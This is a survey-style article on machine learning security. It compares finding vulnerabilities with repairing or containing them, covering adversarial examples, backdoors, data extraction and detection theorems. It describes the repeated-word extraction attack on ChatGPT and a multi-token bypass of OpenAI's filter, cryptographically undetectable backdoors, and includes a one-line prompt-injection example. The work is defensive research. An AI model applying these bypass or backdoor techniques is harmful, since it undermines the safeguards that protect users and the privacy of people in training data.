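# Vulnerability Detection and the Choice of Mitigation in Machine Learning Security

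## Weaknesses, attacks and the two kinds of remedy

Machine learning security is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers in such a system, called weights, until the model gives good answers on a set of examples, so no programmer writes out the rules it follows. The model then handles new inputs, for example by labelling photographs, sorting email or, if it is a language model like the one behind ChatGPT, continuing a piece of text. The field dates from around 2004, when researchers showed that spammers could get past learned spam filters by adding harmless words to their messages.

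Finding a weakness in a model and dealing with it are separate tasks, and people often manage only the first. A diagnosis sometimes identifies what to repair, but at other times it only shows that an existing defence has failed. Some defences work without any diagnosis.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and threat models

A vulnerability, or weakness, is a property of a model, its data or the system around it that lets someone break a security policy. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar definition from the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws. The CERT definition includes unwritten policies, which is useful here because few companies have a written rule against a chatbot revealing a stranger's phone number. Under this definition, whether a flaw is a vulnerability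 also depends on where the model is used. For example, a classifier that misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it is a vulnerability if it runs in a self-driving car, but not if it runs only on a researcher's laptop.

An exploit is a particular way of using a vulnerability. Suppose a website passes whatever visitors type straight to its database. A firewall that drops any request containing a certain database command stops one exploit, but attackers can still use other commands.

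A threat model is a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and wants. For example, the attacker may have a full copy of the weights, or may only be able to send inputs and read the answers. Spring and colleagues point out that security teams and machine learning researchers use the term differently. Security teams derive a threat model from what attackers have done or demonstrably could do, while machine learning researchers usually declare one and tend to choose assumptions that make the mathematics manageable. The most common assumption is that the attacker can replace an input x with x′ only if the change is small by some measure, written ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. This bound is convenient for proofs and experiments, but someone who can alter a file can normally alter as much of it as they like, so a defence that holds within the bound may do nothing against larger changes.

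Five attacks come up again and again:

- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed-limit sign and fooled a Tesla's camera system into driving 50 mph over the limit.
- Data poisoning means planting or altering training records so that the trained model misbehaves. An intruder might feed misleading traffic to a network monitor for weeks, so that the monitor learns at its next retraining to ignore a real break-in.
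- A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present in the input. A road-sign classifier might read every stop sign correctly except those that carry one particular yellow sticker.
- Extraction of training data means getting a model to output material it trained on, for instance a private person's email signature with the phone number in it.
- Prompt injection works through instructions hidden in material that a language model reads, which it then follows against its user's wishes. A web page might contain a line telling any assistant that summarises it to send the user's files elsewhere.

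### Diagnosis and remedy

Vulnerability detection means finding a weakness in a model, its data or its system. Much of it is red teaming, in which developers, or people they hire, attack their own system to see what breaks. The same literature also uses "detection" for run-time detection, a defence that flags hostile inputs as they arrive, much as a spam filter flags messages. A run-time detector can block an attack without showing its operator why the attack would have worked, and it does not change the model.

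A remedy can either repair a weakness, which removes it, or contain it, which leaves it in place and limits what an attacker gains from it. Security practitioners have settled terms for this distinction. According to Spring and colleagues, a "fix" or "remediation" removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, while a "mitigation" only reduces the impact, for example by cutting the system off from the open internet or filtering its inputs. Machine learning papers use "mitigation" for both kinds of remedy. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a correction to a model's internal workings, while *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) uses it for a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model. This wider sense is more convenient for machine learning, as long as "repair" and "containment" are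 used to distinguish the two kinds.

Containment leaves the weakness in place, so it has to hold against every exploit of that weakness, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A real repair makes all of those exploits useless at once. But containment is usually much quicker, and for many flaws in trained models it is the only remedy available.

### Why there is seldom a line to patch

Machine learning systems contain plenty of ordinary software, with the usual bugs. For example, TensorFlow, a widely used library for building models, has had memory errors. A programmer fixes such a bug by finding and changing the faulty line, then releasing a new version. Security teams track these bugs by catalogue number under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) scheme, which works well for them.

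A trained model can have flaws even when its training code is entirely correct. The unwanted behaviour comes from the data and from how training fitted the weights to it. It is typically spread over many weights, each of which also contributes to behaviour that people want to keep. In a thought experiment, Spring and colleagues assigned CVE numbers to such flaws too, and one obstacle was that researchers could not say "what lines of code to change".

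Their main test case was a notice from the CERT Coordination Center. It warned that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts weights step by step to reduce error, are open to arbitrary misclassification. Read literally, the CVE rules qualified the notice for a CVE number. Several analysts at the centre disliked the idea of assigning one because many organisations require themselves to fix every numbered flaw promptly, and the only known remedy for this one amounted to layers of protection around the model.

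Their other test case, a T-shirt, shows more clearly what such layers might look like. Researchers had printed a pattern on the shirt that made two popular image models fail to detect the wearer. An operator could switch to infrared cameras, since a pattern of heat is harder to produce than a printed shirt. A site could require uniforms and have guards enforce the rule. Engineers could add a monitor that looks for the pattern, or make the downstream software less dependent on the model's output. All of these are containment, and none requires knowing which weights are responsible.

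Companies sometimes repair a model. Apple fixed a flaw in Face ID in 2019 by "improving Face ID machine learning models", according to the CVE entry. Apple has released no details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the diagnosis guided the repair or Apple simply trained a better model.

### The word repeated forever

One case illustrates most of these distinctions. In July 2023, a researcher found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a single word forever, wrote the word several hundred times and then switched to unrelated text. Much of that text was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied verbatim from documents in the model's training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) calls this switch "divergence".

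OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers identified memorised text by assembling nine terabytes of public web text and searching it for exact matches of at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words). To choose this threshold, they checked news articles written after the web text was collected. Apart from direct quotations, no article matched the older text for more than 25 tokens in a row, and they doubled that figure to be safe. For about $200 in fees, they recovered over 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details, and about one in six contained some that the model had memorised.

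Earlier tests had not revealed this. Under ordinary prompting, only 0.02 per cent of ChatGPT's output tokens belonged to copied passages, which made it look like the most private model in the study. To find out why, Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, gave ChatGPT the beginning of each, and asked it to continue. It produced the next 50 tokens correctly for 3.5 per cent of the passages. A related model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation did so for 75 per cent of the same passages. The conversational tuning had therefore hidden the memorised text without removing it.

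The exploit relied on two weaknesses. The model had memorised a good deal of its training data, and certain inputs could make it abandon its fine-tuned behaviour. The researchers told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing. Around the time of publication, OpenAI began refusing prompts that repeated a single token many times.

That filter closely matched the published attack. Nasr and colleagues had reported that only single-token words led to leaks. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood, security engineers at Dropbox, found that repeated sequences of more than one token passed the filter and still caused divergence. GPT-3.5, the model in the original study, returned passages from a software manual, with more than 100 tokens matching the published text. GPT-4 returned a long stretch of the Book of Genesis, but this is weaker evidence because the Bible is all over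 the web, the wording matched closely but not exactly, and the passage did not appear on every attempt. Dropbox reported its findings on 24 January. By 29 January the prompt filter also covered the longer sequences, but the model behind it was unchanged.

The peer-reviewed version of the original study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), made it clearer how much remained behind the filter. It describes a second way to extract training data, which involves no repetition. OpenAI lets customers train its models further on their own examples, and the researchers used 1,000 examples to draw GPT-3.5 back towards plain text completion. Afterwards 16.9 per cent of its output tokens belonged to copied passages, up from 0.08 per cent, not counting text that appeared in the examples themselves. The researchers expect it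 to be harder to block this method without significant changes to the training service.

Divergence turned out to be common too. All twelve open models that Nasr and colleagues tried showed it, and so did Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, in 44 per cent of 3,750 attempts. But those models rarely leaked anything when they diverged: in Gemini's case 0.35 per cent of the tokens in divergent outputs were copies, from 23 documents. The two weaknesses can therefore occur in very different proportions, and a remedy for one need not touch the other. (All these experiments used models available in late 2023 and 2024, so the rates do not carry over to current products.)

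In 2025, Yona and colleagues gave the first mechanical explanation of the divergence. Standard language models weigh tokens against one another by a score called attention, and they give the first token far more of it than its meaning warrants. Researchers call this an attention sink and believe it helps the model write fluently. Yona and colleagues traced how the sink arises in LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, and found similar patterns in several other models. The first attention layer marks the opening token. A particular neuron then responds to the mark by adding very large values to the model's internal representation of that token, and these values attract attention in the layers that follow.

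A long run of identical tokens defeats the marking step. If a text begins with k fixed tokens followed by n copies of a token x, the share of attention left for the first k tokens shrinks towards zero as n grows, because attention shares add up to one. The representation of the last copy then approaches what the model would compute for x alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove this in the limit and observe it in LLaMA-2 within 500 repetitions. The model treats the copies as first tokens, attention concentrates on them, and the output goes wrong. When the researchers set the neuron's contribution to zero, the abnormal values dropped, which is good evidence that the neuron causes them.

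They used their understanding of the mechanism to build a new exploit from similar tokens instead of identical ones, which would get past a filter that looks only for repetition. They also designed a correction that targets the mechanism, and they report that it stops the divergence without harming performance elsewhere. That would count as a repair, with some limits. The work covers open models, because outsiders cannot inspect ChatGPT's weights. The proof concerns a single repeated token, so the longer sequences from Dropbox still need further explanation. The correction deals only with divergence, so whatever the model has memorised stays in the weights, where another exploit might reach it.

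### Five roles a finding can play

The most direct use of a finding is to show where to repair the model. In the work on attention sinks, for example, the correction acts on the mechanism identified in the diagnosis. Besides being in the right place, a change must remove the fault and leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

Developers can also use a finding as a source of training examples. In adversarial training, they collect successful attacks, pair them with the correct responses, and train the model on the pairs. They do not need to know where in the weights the fault lies. For instance, OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT to decline requests to repeat a word forever. However, the model may learn to handle the examples and little else.

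Other findings test a remedy. The Dropbox engineers showed that an existing defence covered only part of a known kind of weakness. The most demanding test of this sort is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

If the same flaw appears in model after model and no repair holds, this may show that the whole class of flaw must be contained. The CERT notice on gradient descent was a finding of this sort. Nasr and colleagues in effect reported another when they advised against training and deploying language models for privacy-sensitive uses without extreme safeguards. Containment means assuming that the model will sometimes fail and designing the system to limit the consequences.

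Finally, developers can choose some defences without first finding a specific vulnerability. They can remove duplicated text from a training set, which tends to reduce memorisation, before anyone knows which passages the model would have leaked. They can also use differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit how much any single record can influence the trained model. Denying a chatbot access to customer records protects those records from every prompt that might have extracted them through the chatbot, including prompts a red team never finds. Developers still need diagnosis to measure how much risk remains.

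## What theorems say about detecting, correcting and removing

A theorem about a defence can cover every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, whereas an experiment can only show that the defence stopped the attacks somebody tried. But the assumptions are usually narrow, so most of these theorems concern small changes to an input, or models much simpler than commercial ones. Some of the defences in the proofs would also take far too long to run. The theorems still help in choosing a defence, because they show when a remedy that looks easier is not much easier, and when a defender can fix a problem without first detecting it.

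### Rejecting an altered input

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that the gap in difficulty between detecting adversarial examples at run time and classifying them correctly is smaller than it appears. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an altered photograph and refuse to answer, while a robust classifier has to give it the right label.

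He treats a detector as a classifier with one extra output, "reject". The detector is robust at distance ε on an input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects. It may not reject x itself, because otherwise a detector that rejected everything would count as perfectly robust. An ordinary classifier cannot reject, so to be robust at the same distance it must label every altered version correctly.

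The theorem is that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can build a classifier robust at distance ε/2, on at least as large a share of inputs and with no new training data. The classifier first runs the detector on its input x̂, which may have been altered. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs it. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all the points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for that point.

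To see why this works, suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search cannot come up empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may land on some other point x′, but the triangle inequality keeps x′ close to x:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector is robust at distance ε, so any point within ε of x that it accepts gets the right label.

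The converse also holds. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, a detector can search the points within ε/2 of its input and reject the input if the classifier gives any of them a different label. An unaltered x passes this test because the classifier gives the same label throughout its neighbourhood. If an attacker moves x by up to ε and obtains a wrong label, the point halfway between the original and altered inputs lies within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point correctly, so the detector finds a disagreement and rejects the altered input. This construction loses some accuracy because the detector may also reject clean inputs on which the classifier was not robust.

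The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, since it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. But it can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. Tramèr's classifier decodes the same way, with the clean input as the valid message and the attacker's change as noise.

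A reject option therefore roughly doubles the size of the change that a defence can withstand. This is useful, but much less than people expected from detection. The main gap in the argument is that the classifier in the proof has to search for an accepted point near x̂. For a neural network, that search is an intractable optimisation problem, so nobody could deploy the classifier. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier were equally robust.

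### Fourteen detectors that claimed too much

Tramèr mainly uses the theorem to check published claims. His hypothetical example involves two defences on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The first is an ordinary classifier that is said to label 90 per cent of the images correctly when an attacker may change every colour value by up to 4/255 of the full range. The second has a reject option and is said to achieve the same 90 per cent for changes of up to 8/255.

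A detector that achieves 90 per cent at 8/255 yields a classifier that achieves 90 per cent at 4/255, so anyone who doubts a claim to have built the classifier should also doubt a claim to have built the detector. Most researchers would doubt the classifier claim, because the best known result under those conditions was about 79 per cent. They would probably be less suspicious of the detector claim, because there was no comparable record for detectors.

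He then examined 14 published detectors. Many of the papers reported only a false-alarm rate and a miss rate, so he added these to the model's ordinary error rate and subtracted the total from 100 per cent to get a lower bound on the robustness each paper claimed. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was better than the best one known. For instance, a CIFAR-10 detector from 2019 implied a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy at a distance where the best known classifier had 30 per cent.

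Tramèr describes all 12 as far beyond the state of the art, which slightly overstates some of the results, since the comparison was 43 per cent against 36 for one detector and 7 against 5 for another. At the other extreme, a 2021 detector for handwritten digits supposedly caught at least 95 per cent of attacks that could alter an image by more than the average distance to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could replace one digit with another.

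Such results usually arise because researchers test a detector on a fixed set of attacks and conclude that it stops all attacks. Some researchers try adaptive attacks, but probably not strong enough ones. Stronger attacks have since broken several of the 14 detectors, including some in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 test of ten detection methods.

The check can show that a claim is implausible but not that it is false, because a detector could in principle be as good as claimed if unlimited computing time made robust classification much easier. Tramèr doubts that it would. Adversarial training can already reach 100 per cent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but not on new images, so the limit seems to be data more than computing power. The argument seems reasonable, though it rests on what researchers knew how to do in 2022.

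The theorem also requires a distance metric, which must satisfy the triangle inequality. Researchers usually describe an adversarial patch, such as the printed T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from image models, by its size. Patch size does not satisfy the inequality, so the proof does not apply to patches.

### Detectors with guarantees

Certified defences come with a proof that covers every attack within a stated distance. In Tramèr's comparison, their results closely matched the theorem. The best certified classifier on CIFAR-10 had 39 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37 per cent at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier had 33 per cent and the detector 32 per cent.

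A newer certified detector, from October 2026, is easier to run. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, start from the observation that an attacker who can move an input only a short distance cannot push it far past the boundary between two labels. Let the margin q be the lead of the top label's score over the runner-up, and let L, the Lipschitz constant, be a cap on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. If x̂ is a successful attack on x at ordinary straight-line distance ε or less, then

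q(x̂) ≤ √2·L·ε − q(x)

Since q(x) cannot be negative, every such x̂ has a margin of at most √2·L·ε. A detector that rejects every input with a margin this small catches every attack within the stated distance.

The researchers tried this on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a type of network designed so that L equals 1. The detector caught every attack, as the proof requires, but it also rejected many clean images:

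| Distance ε | Attacks caught | Clean images rejected | Highest possible score by Tramèr's measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100% | 10.5% | 89.5% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 31.5% | 68.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 58.5% | 41.5% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0% |

The last column is 100 per cent minus the share of clean images rejected, since Tramèr counts those rejections as errors. It shows why perfect detection does not contradict his theorem, because Zhang and colleagues define a certified detector only by the attacks it catches, so one that rejected everything would qualify. They acknowledge this and also report false alarms. The distances are also small, since changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 4.6 levels out of 255 gives a distance of 1.0.

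For ordinary networks nobody can compute a useful value of L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each input. The guarantee holds only where the estimate is high enough. On a standard CIFAR-10 network at distance 0.1, their two detectors rejected every attack in the test and about 30 per cent of clean images. The guarantee covered about three quarters of the attacks. An operator could not check whether it covers a particular attack, because that depends on the unaltered original, which the operator never sees.

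They also found that adversarially training the network helps the detector. At distance 0.5, it cut one detector's false alarm rate from 93.6 to 32.2 per cent. This is roughly what one would expect from Tramèr's equivalence, because a more robust classifier should make a better detector possible.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, makes the bolder claim that adversarial examples leave unavoidable traces, and reports over 95 per cent accuracy on 12 of 13 types of attack. Its detector compares an image's neighbours in two representations. One is the network's internal representation, and the other is made by rounding each pixel to a nearby prime number, up or down according to a secret key. An attack tends to disturb the two sets of neighbours differently.

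The proof guarantees a discrepancy only if the attack creates a large enough gap among the neighbours in the network's representation, and an attacker can try to avoid this. Kaul and colleagues designed attacks to keep the two representations consistent without access to the secret key, and the detector's accuracy fell to between 84 and 90 per cent. Outsiders with more interest in breaking the detector may well reduce its accuracy further.

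### Flagging a hostile input or answering it

Tramèr's theorem ignores computing time and covers only small alterations. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies a similar question for attackers and defenders with limited resources. It calls recognising hostile inputs "defence by detection" and answering them correctly "defence by mitigation", a narrower use of "mitigation" than usual.

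Gluch and Goldwasser proved that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification, meaning that if one is achievable, so is the other. The equivalence does not hold for generative tasks, where a question can have many good answers. They constructed a generative task that, given certain cryptographic assumptions, a defender can protect by mitigation but provably not by detection. The mitigation also needs far fewer samples than the original training.

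A revised version appeared in October 2026 with a third author and a new title, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* Its abstract no longer lists the equivalence for classification among the results. The separation for generative tasks appears to survive in different terms. The paper now compares a defender who publishes a fixed model and a rule for flagging inputs with a defender who also does some computation after seeing each input. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove that this extra computation can make a defence strictly stronger than any fixed model that takes the same resources to train.

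The task in the proof is artificial, but it shows how a defender can handle a hostile question without recognising it. The task uses a long calculation that nobody can speed up by running its steps in parallel. Each question is a certified snapshot of the calculation at some step ℓ, and a correct answer is any valid snapshot at least √ℓ steps further on. Half of the questions are encrypted, which hides the value of ℓ.

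Suppose the developer can train a model for about S steps. The attacker asks the model a question, feeds the answer back as the next question, and repeats. A model that never failed would, after roughly √S rounds, have gone further than S steps of training could take it, so it must fail in some round. The questions are encrypted and the attacker holds the key, so it can check every answer and find the question that the model gets wrong. That question looks to the defender like any other encrypted question, so no flagging rule can pick it out.

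A defender who computes after seeing the question can still mitigate the attack. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, so the defender can advance the snapshot by about √S steps, roughly the square root of the training budget, and return the result. The defender does this without ever learning that the question was hostile.

Gluch and colleagues connect this with experiments by Zaremba and others, in which language models that reason before answering resisted many attacks better when they had more time to reason. The connection is loose, because the defender in the proof runs a separate calculation instead of using the trained model to answer. Gluch and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Croce and others, in which none of the defences that did extra work at run time improved on fixed ones.

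For classification, the new version has a different main result. If a task is learnable with modest resources, then at least one of the following exists:

- a single attack that fools every defender with less than about the square root of the attacker's computing resources, while its inputs look natural to those defenders;
- a defence that withstands every attacker with less than about the square root of the defender's resources.

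One example of the first case uses public-key encryption. Every natural input contains a bit in both encrypted and plain form, and the correct label is that bit. A model can easily learn to read the plain copy. An attacker then sends inputs in which the plain copy is replaced with an independent random bit. Without the decryption key, no efficient defender can label these inputs reliably or even distinguish them from natural ones.

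Gluch and colleagues regard both cases as good news, because a developer who faces an unbeatable attack can stop searching for a better model. Containment outside the model would still be worth trying. However, the proof gives no practical way to tell which case applies to a real task, and the guarantees are weak. At one setting of the parameters, the attack makes small defenders wrong at least 21 per cent of the time. The corresponding defence allows an error rate of up to 54 per cent, or higher if the attack changes the rate of flagged inputs by at least a tenth of a percentage point.

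The proof also shows where generative models make detection harder. The defence it constructs can flag an input when two models disagree about the label. If only one label is right, a disagreement means that at least one model is wrong. But two different summaries of the same article can both be fine, so disagreement between them is only weak evidence that the article was hostile.

### Backdoors that no test can find

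The seller of a model may also have tampered with it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The model is 90 per cent accurate, but the seller has built it to accept a fraudulent return as honest if the return is changed slightly. The change needed, such as a particular abbreviation of the street address, differs from return to return. Only the seller can work it out, and charges tax evaders for doing so.

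Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that the seller of a model can sometimes hide a backdoor from every efficient test. One of their constructions uses a digital signature, which others can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The seller can slightly alter any input so that it carries a valid signature, which triggers the backdoor. A buyer who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor.

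Another construction covers buyers who can inspect the whole model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as showing that no efficient procedure can distinguish the backdoored model from the original. These results depend on cryptographic assumptions, so an efficient test for such a backdoor would also break encryption that experts currently consider secure.

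Vulnerability detection cannot work against backdoors of this kind, and neither can any repair that starts by locating the fault. Scanning a model may still catch cruder backdoors, which practical scanners are designed to find, but a clean scan cannot prove that the model is safe.

### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes remove even an undetectable backdoor. They compared this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors.

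Suppose a program P is supposed to add and subtract whole numbers modulo n, meaning that results wrap around after n − 1. It gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of its inputs, scattered at random, and nobody knows which ones. To add x and y safely, pick a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, and then use P again to add the two results. If all three calls are correct, the answer is right, because

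(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y

For example, take n = 100, x = 38, y = 45 and u = 71. The first call gives 9, the second gives 74, and the third gives 83, which is 38 + 45. Each call has about a 15 per cent chance of hitting a faulty input, so the procedure fails at most about 45 per cent of the time. Because that is below half, repeating the procedure with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error less likely. With 1,001 repetitions, that answer is wrong less than once in a thousand times, even if each repetition fails 45 per cent of the time.

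This procedure uses the fact that the answer to one sum follows from the answers to other, random sums, so the user doesn't need to find the faulty inputs. If P had a backdoor at one particular pair x and y, the user would hardly ever ask P for x + y directly.

The procedure depends on the assumption that errors are scattered at random. An attacker could make P wrong on every sum that begins with one chosen x, which is only one addition in n. The procedure always starts by using P to compute x + u, so it would fail for that x every time. A defence against a deliberate attacker therefore has to choose its queries so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random input. Goldwasser and colleagues give two such defences for machine learning models.

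A local mitigator takes one input and returns a safe label for it. If the true labels are close to a linear function of the input, the label of one point follows from the labels of other points that combine to give it. The mitigator chooses these other points at random, with each one distributed like natural data, and queries the suspect model on them. The final answer is within a set tolerance of what a clean model would have given. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar construction for polynomials, in which the label may also depend on products and powers of the inputs.

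A global mitigator returns an entire clean model. One such mitigator works when the true labels are close to a so-called Fourier-heavy function, such as a shallow decision tree or a function that depends on only a few input variables. A few numbers, each an average over all inputs, largely describe such a function. A backdoor that affects few inputs hardly changes these averages, so the mitigator can estimate them from the suspect model and build a new one. Mitigation is worthwhile only if it requires fewer resources than training a model from scratch, since otherwise the buyer would not need the seller.

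In both cases the assumptions are about the true labels. The buyer needs to know nothing about the model except that it is accurate on average, which is easy to measure on fresh examples. The mitigator does not need to see the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such method can work for every distribution of data. It is hard to see what could replace the addition identity for a photograph of a cat, since nobody knows how to work out the photograph's label from the labels of other, random photographs. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models, which seems a fair description.

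### Why the kind of threat still matters

A defender who does not need to find the backdoor still needs to know what kind of attack to expect. One example is randomised smoothing, a popular defence against adversarial examples that at first sight closely resembles Goldwasser and colleagues' method. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and takes a vote among the model's answers. If the model is right about most points near the input, a small alteration provably cannot change the result of the vote. Zhang and colleagues use randomised smoothing as one of their comparisons.

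The proof assumes that the model classifies most nearby points correctly. That may be reasonable for an honestly trained model that receives a hostile input, but a dishonest seller, or someone who can poison an honest developer's training data, can make the model misclassify the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input. The noisy copies then all fall in the corrupted region, and the vote returns the wrong label. The neighbourhood is such a small part of all possible inputs that overall accuracy hardly changes. The mitigators of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by querying the model on points spread over the whole distribution.

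Smoothing can help against some backdoors. According to Christiano and colleagues, the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors includes a method, much like smoothing, for removing backdoors from models that satisfy a certain smoothness assumption. But a buyer would need some reason to believe that a model from an untrusted source satisfies this assumption.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Christiano and colleagues asked what a defender can do at run time, with a suspect model and the particular input that may set off its backdoor. This is easier than judging the model alone, so undetectable backdoors do not settle the question. They define the problem as a game:

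1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed, and an honest function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

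The random choice of trigger gives the defender a chance. If the attacker could choose the trigger too, the honest and backdoored functions could simply swap roles, and nothing would distinguish them. The game differs from removal without detection in several other ways:

| | Removal without detection | The defendability game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the data and the true labels? | Nature | The attacker |
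| Who chooses the input under attack? | The attacker | Chance |
| What can the defender see of the model? | Its answers to queries | Its full description |
| Can the true labels contain noise? | Yes | No |
| What must the defender do? | Give a good label that does not depend on any backdoor | Tell whether this input is the trigger |

Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, a class is defendable with near certainty exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it roughly measures how many examples are needed to learn a function in the class.

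The defence is to relearn the function. The defender labels about m random inputs with the suspect model and uses them to predict the label of the input in question. A prediction that differs from the model's label counts as a vote for a backdoor. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes the majority vote.

The number m has to be much larger than d, or the predictions will be poor. It also has to stay near 1/(5ε), or the samples will too often include an input that the attacker has altered. The defence therefore works better against backdoors that alter fewer inputs. If d = 1,000 and a backdoor alters one input in ten million, m can be about two million, and the defender goes wrong only about 0.15 per cent of the time. If the backdoor alters one input in 10,000, m can be only about 2,000, and the proof no longer gives a useful guarantee.

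The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. If the class is efficiently learnable, a faster method exists, so an efficient defence does too. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, which cover more or less anything a program of reasonable size can compute.

That proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that programs can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two rewritten programs with the same behaviour. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random, inserts a wrong answer at the trigger x*, and obfuscates the result. Even given the program and the trigger, an efficient defender can do little better than guess.

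Large neural networks can compute such functions in principle, so the theorem rules out a defence that works for all of them. Ordinary backdoors may be easier to catch. The attacker in the proof constructs the function using elaborate cryptography, whereas an ordinary attacker might just add poisoned images to a training set.

Decision trees can be defended against backdoors much faster than they can be learned. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the label. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth k receives one input in 2ᵏ. Suppose a backdoor alters the labels of no more than about one input in a trillion, or 2⁻⁴⁰. Then any input that triggers it must reach a leaf at depth 20 or more in either the honest tree or the backdoored one, because otherwise the two trees would disagree on too many inputs. In an honest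 tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a thousand reaches that depth. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf.

This check takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no examples. It works because the defender can read the tree's structure and knows what a hidden exception looks like there. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks exist for other functions that, like trees, give the same answer across whole regions of inputs. They have not found a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and they leave open whether shallow circuits are one.

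## Experiments on whether locating a fault shows where to repair it

The mitigators of Goldwasser and colleagues clean up a model without examining its internals. Most people would instead start by finding the part of the model that produces the unwanted behaviour and changing it, as a programmer or mechanic would. Tests of this approach on language models have had mixed results. Most of the experiments concern memorised facts, which are convenient because an experimenter can pick one, try to change it and check the model's answer.

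### Causal tracing

A language model processes text in layers, keeping a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each layer adds two contributions to that vector, one from attention between tokens and one from a small network called an MLP, which works on one token at a time.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find out which of these vectors matter when a model recalls a fact. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle":

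1. In the clean run, they record every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses track of the subject and usually gives a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite one vector, at token i and layer l, with its value from the clean run. The model then finishes the calculation as usual.

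The indirect effect of that vector is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of the right answer:

IE(i, l) = P(Seattle | noise, clean vector restored at i, l) − P(Seattle | noise)

A large effect means that this one vector carries enough information to bring the answer back. Meng and colleagues averaged the effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them. MLP contributions at this token recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6, so the researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its name.

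### Writing a new fact into one layer

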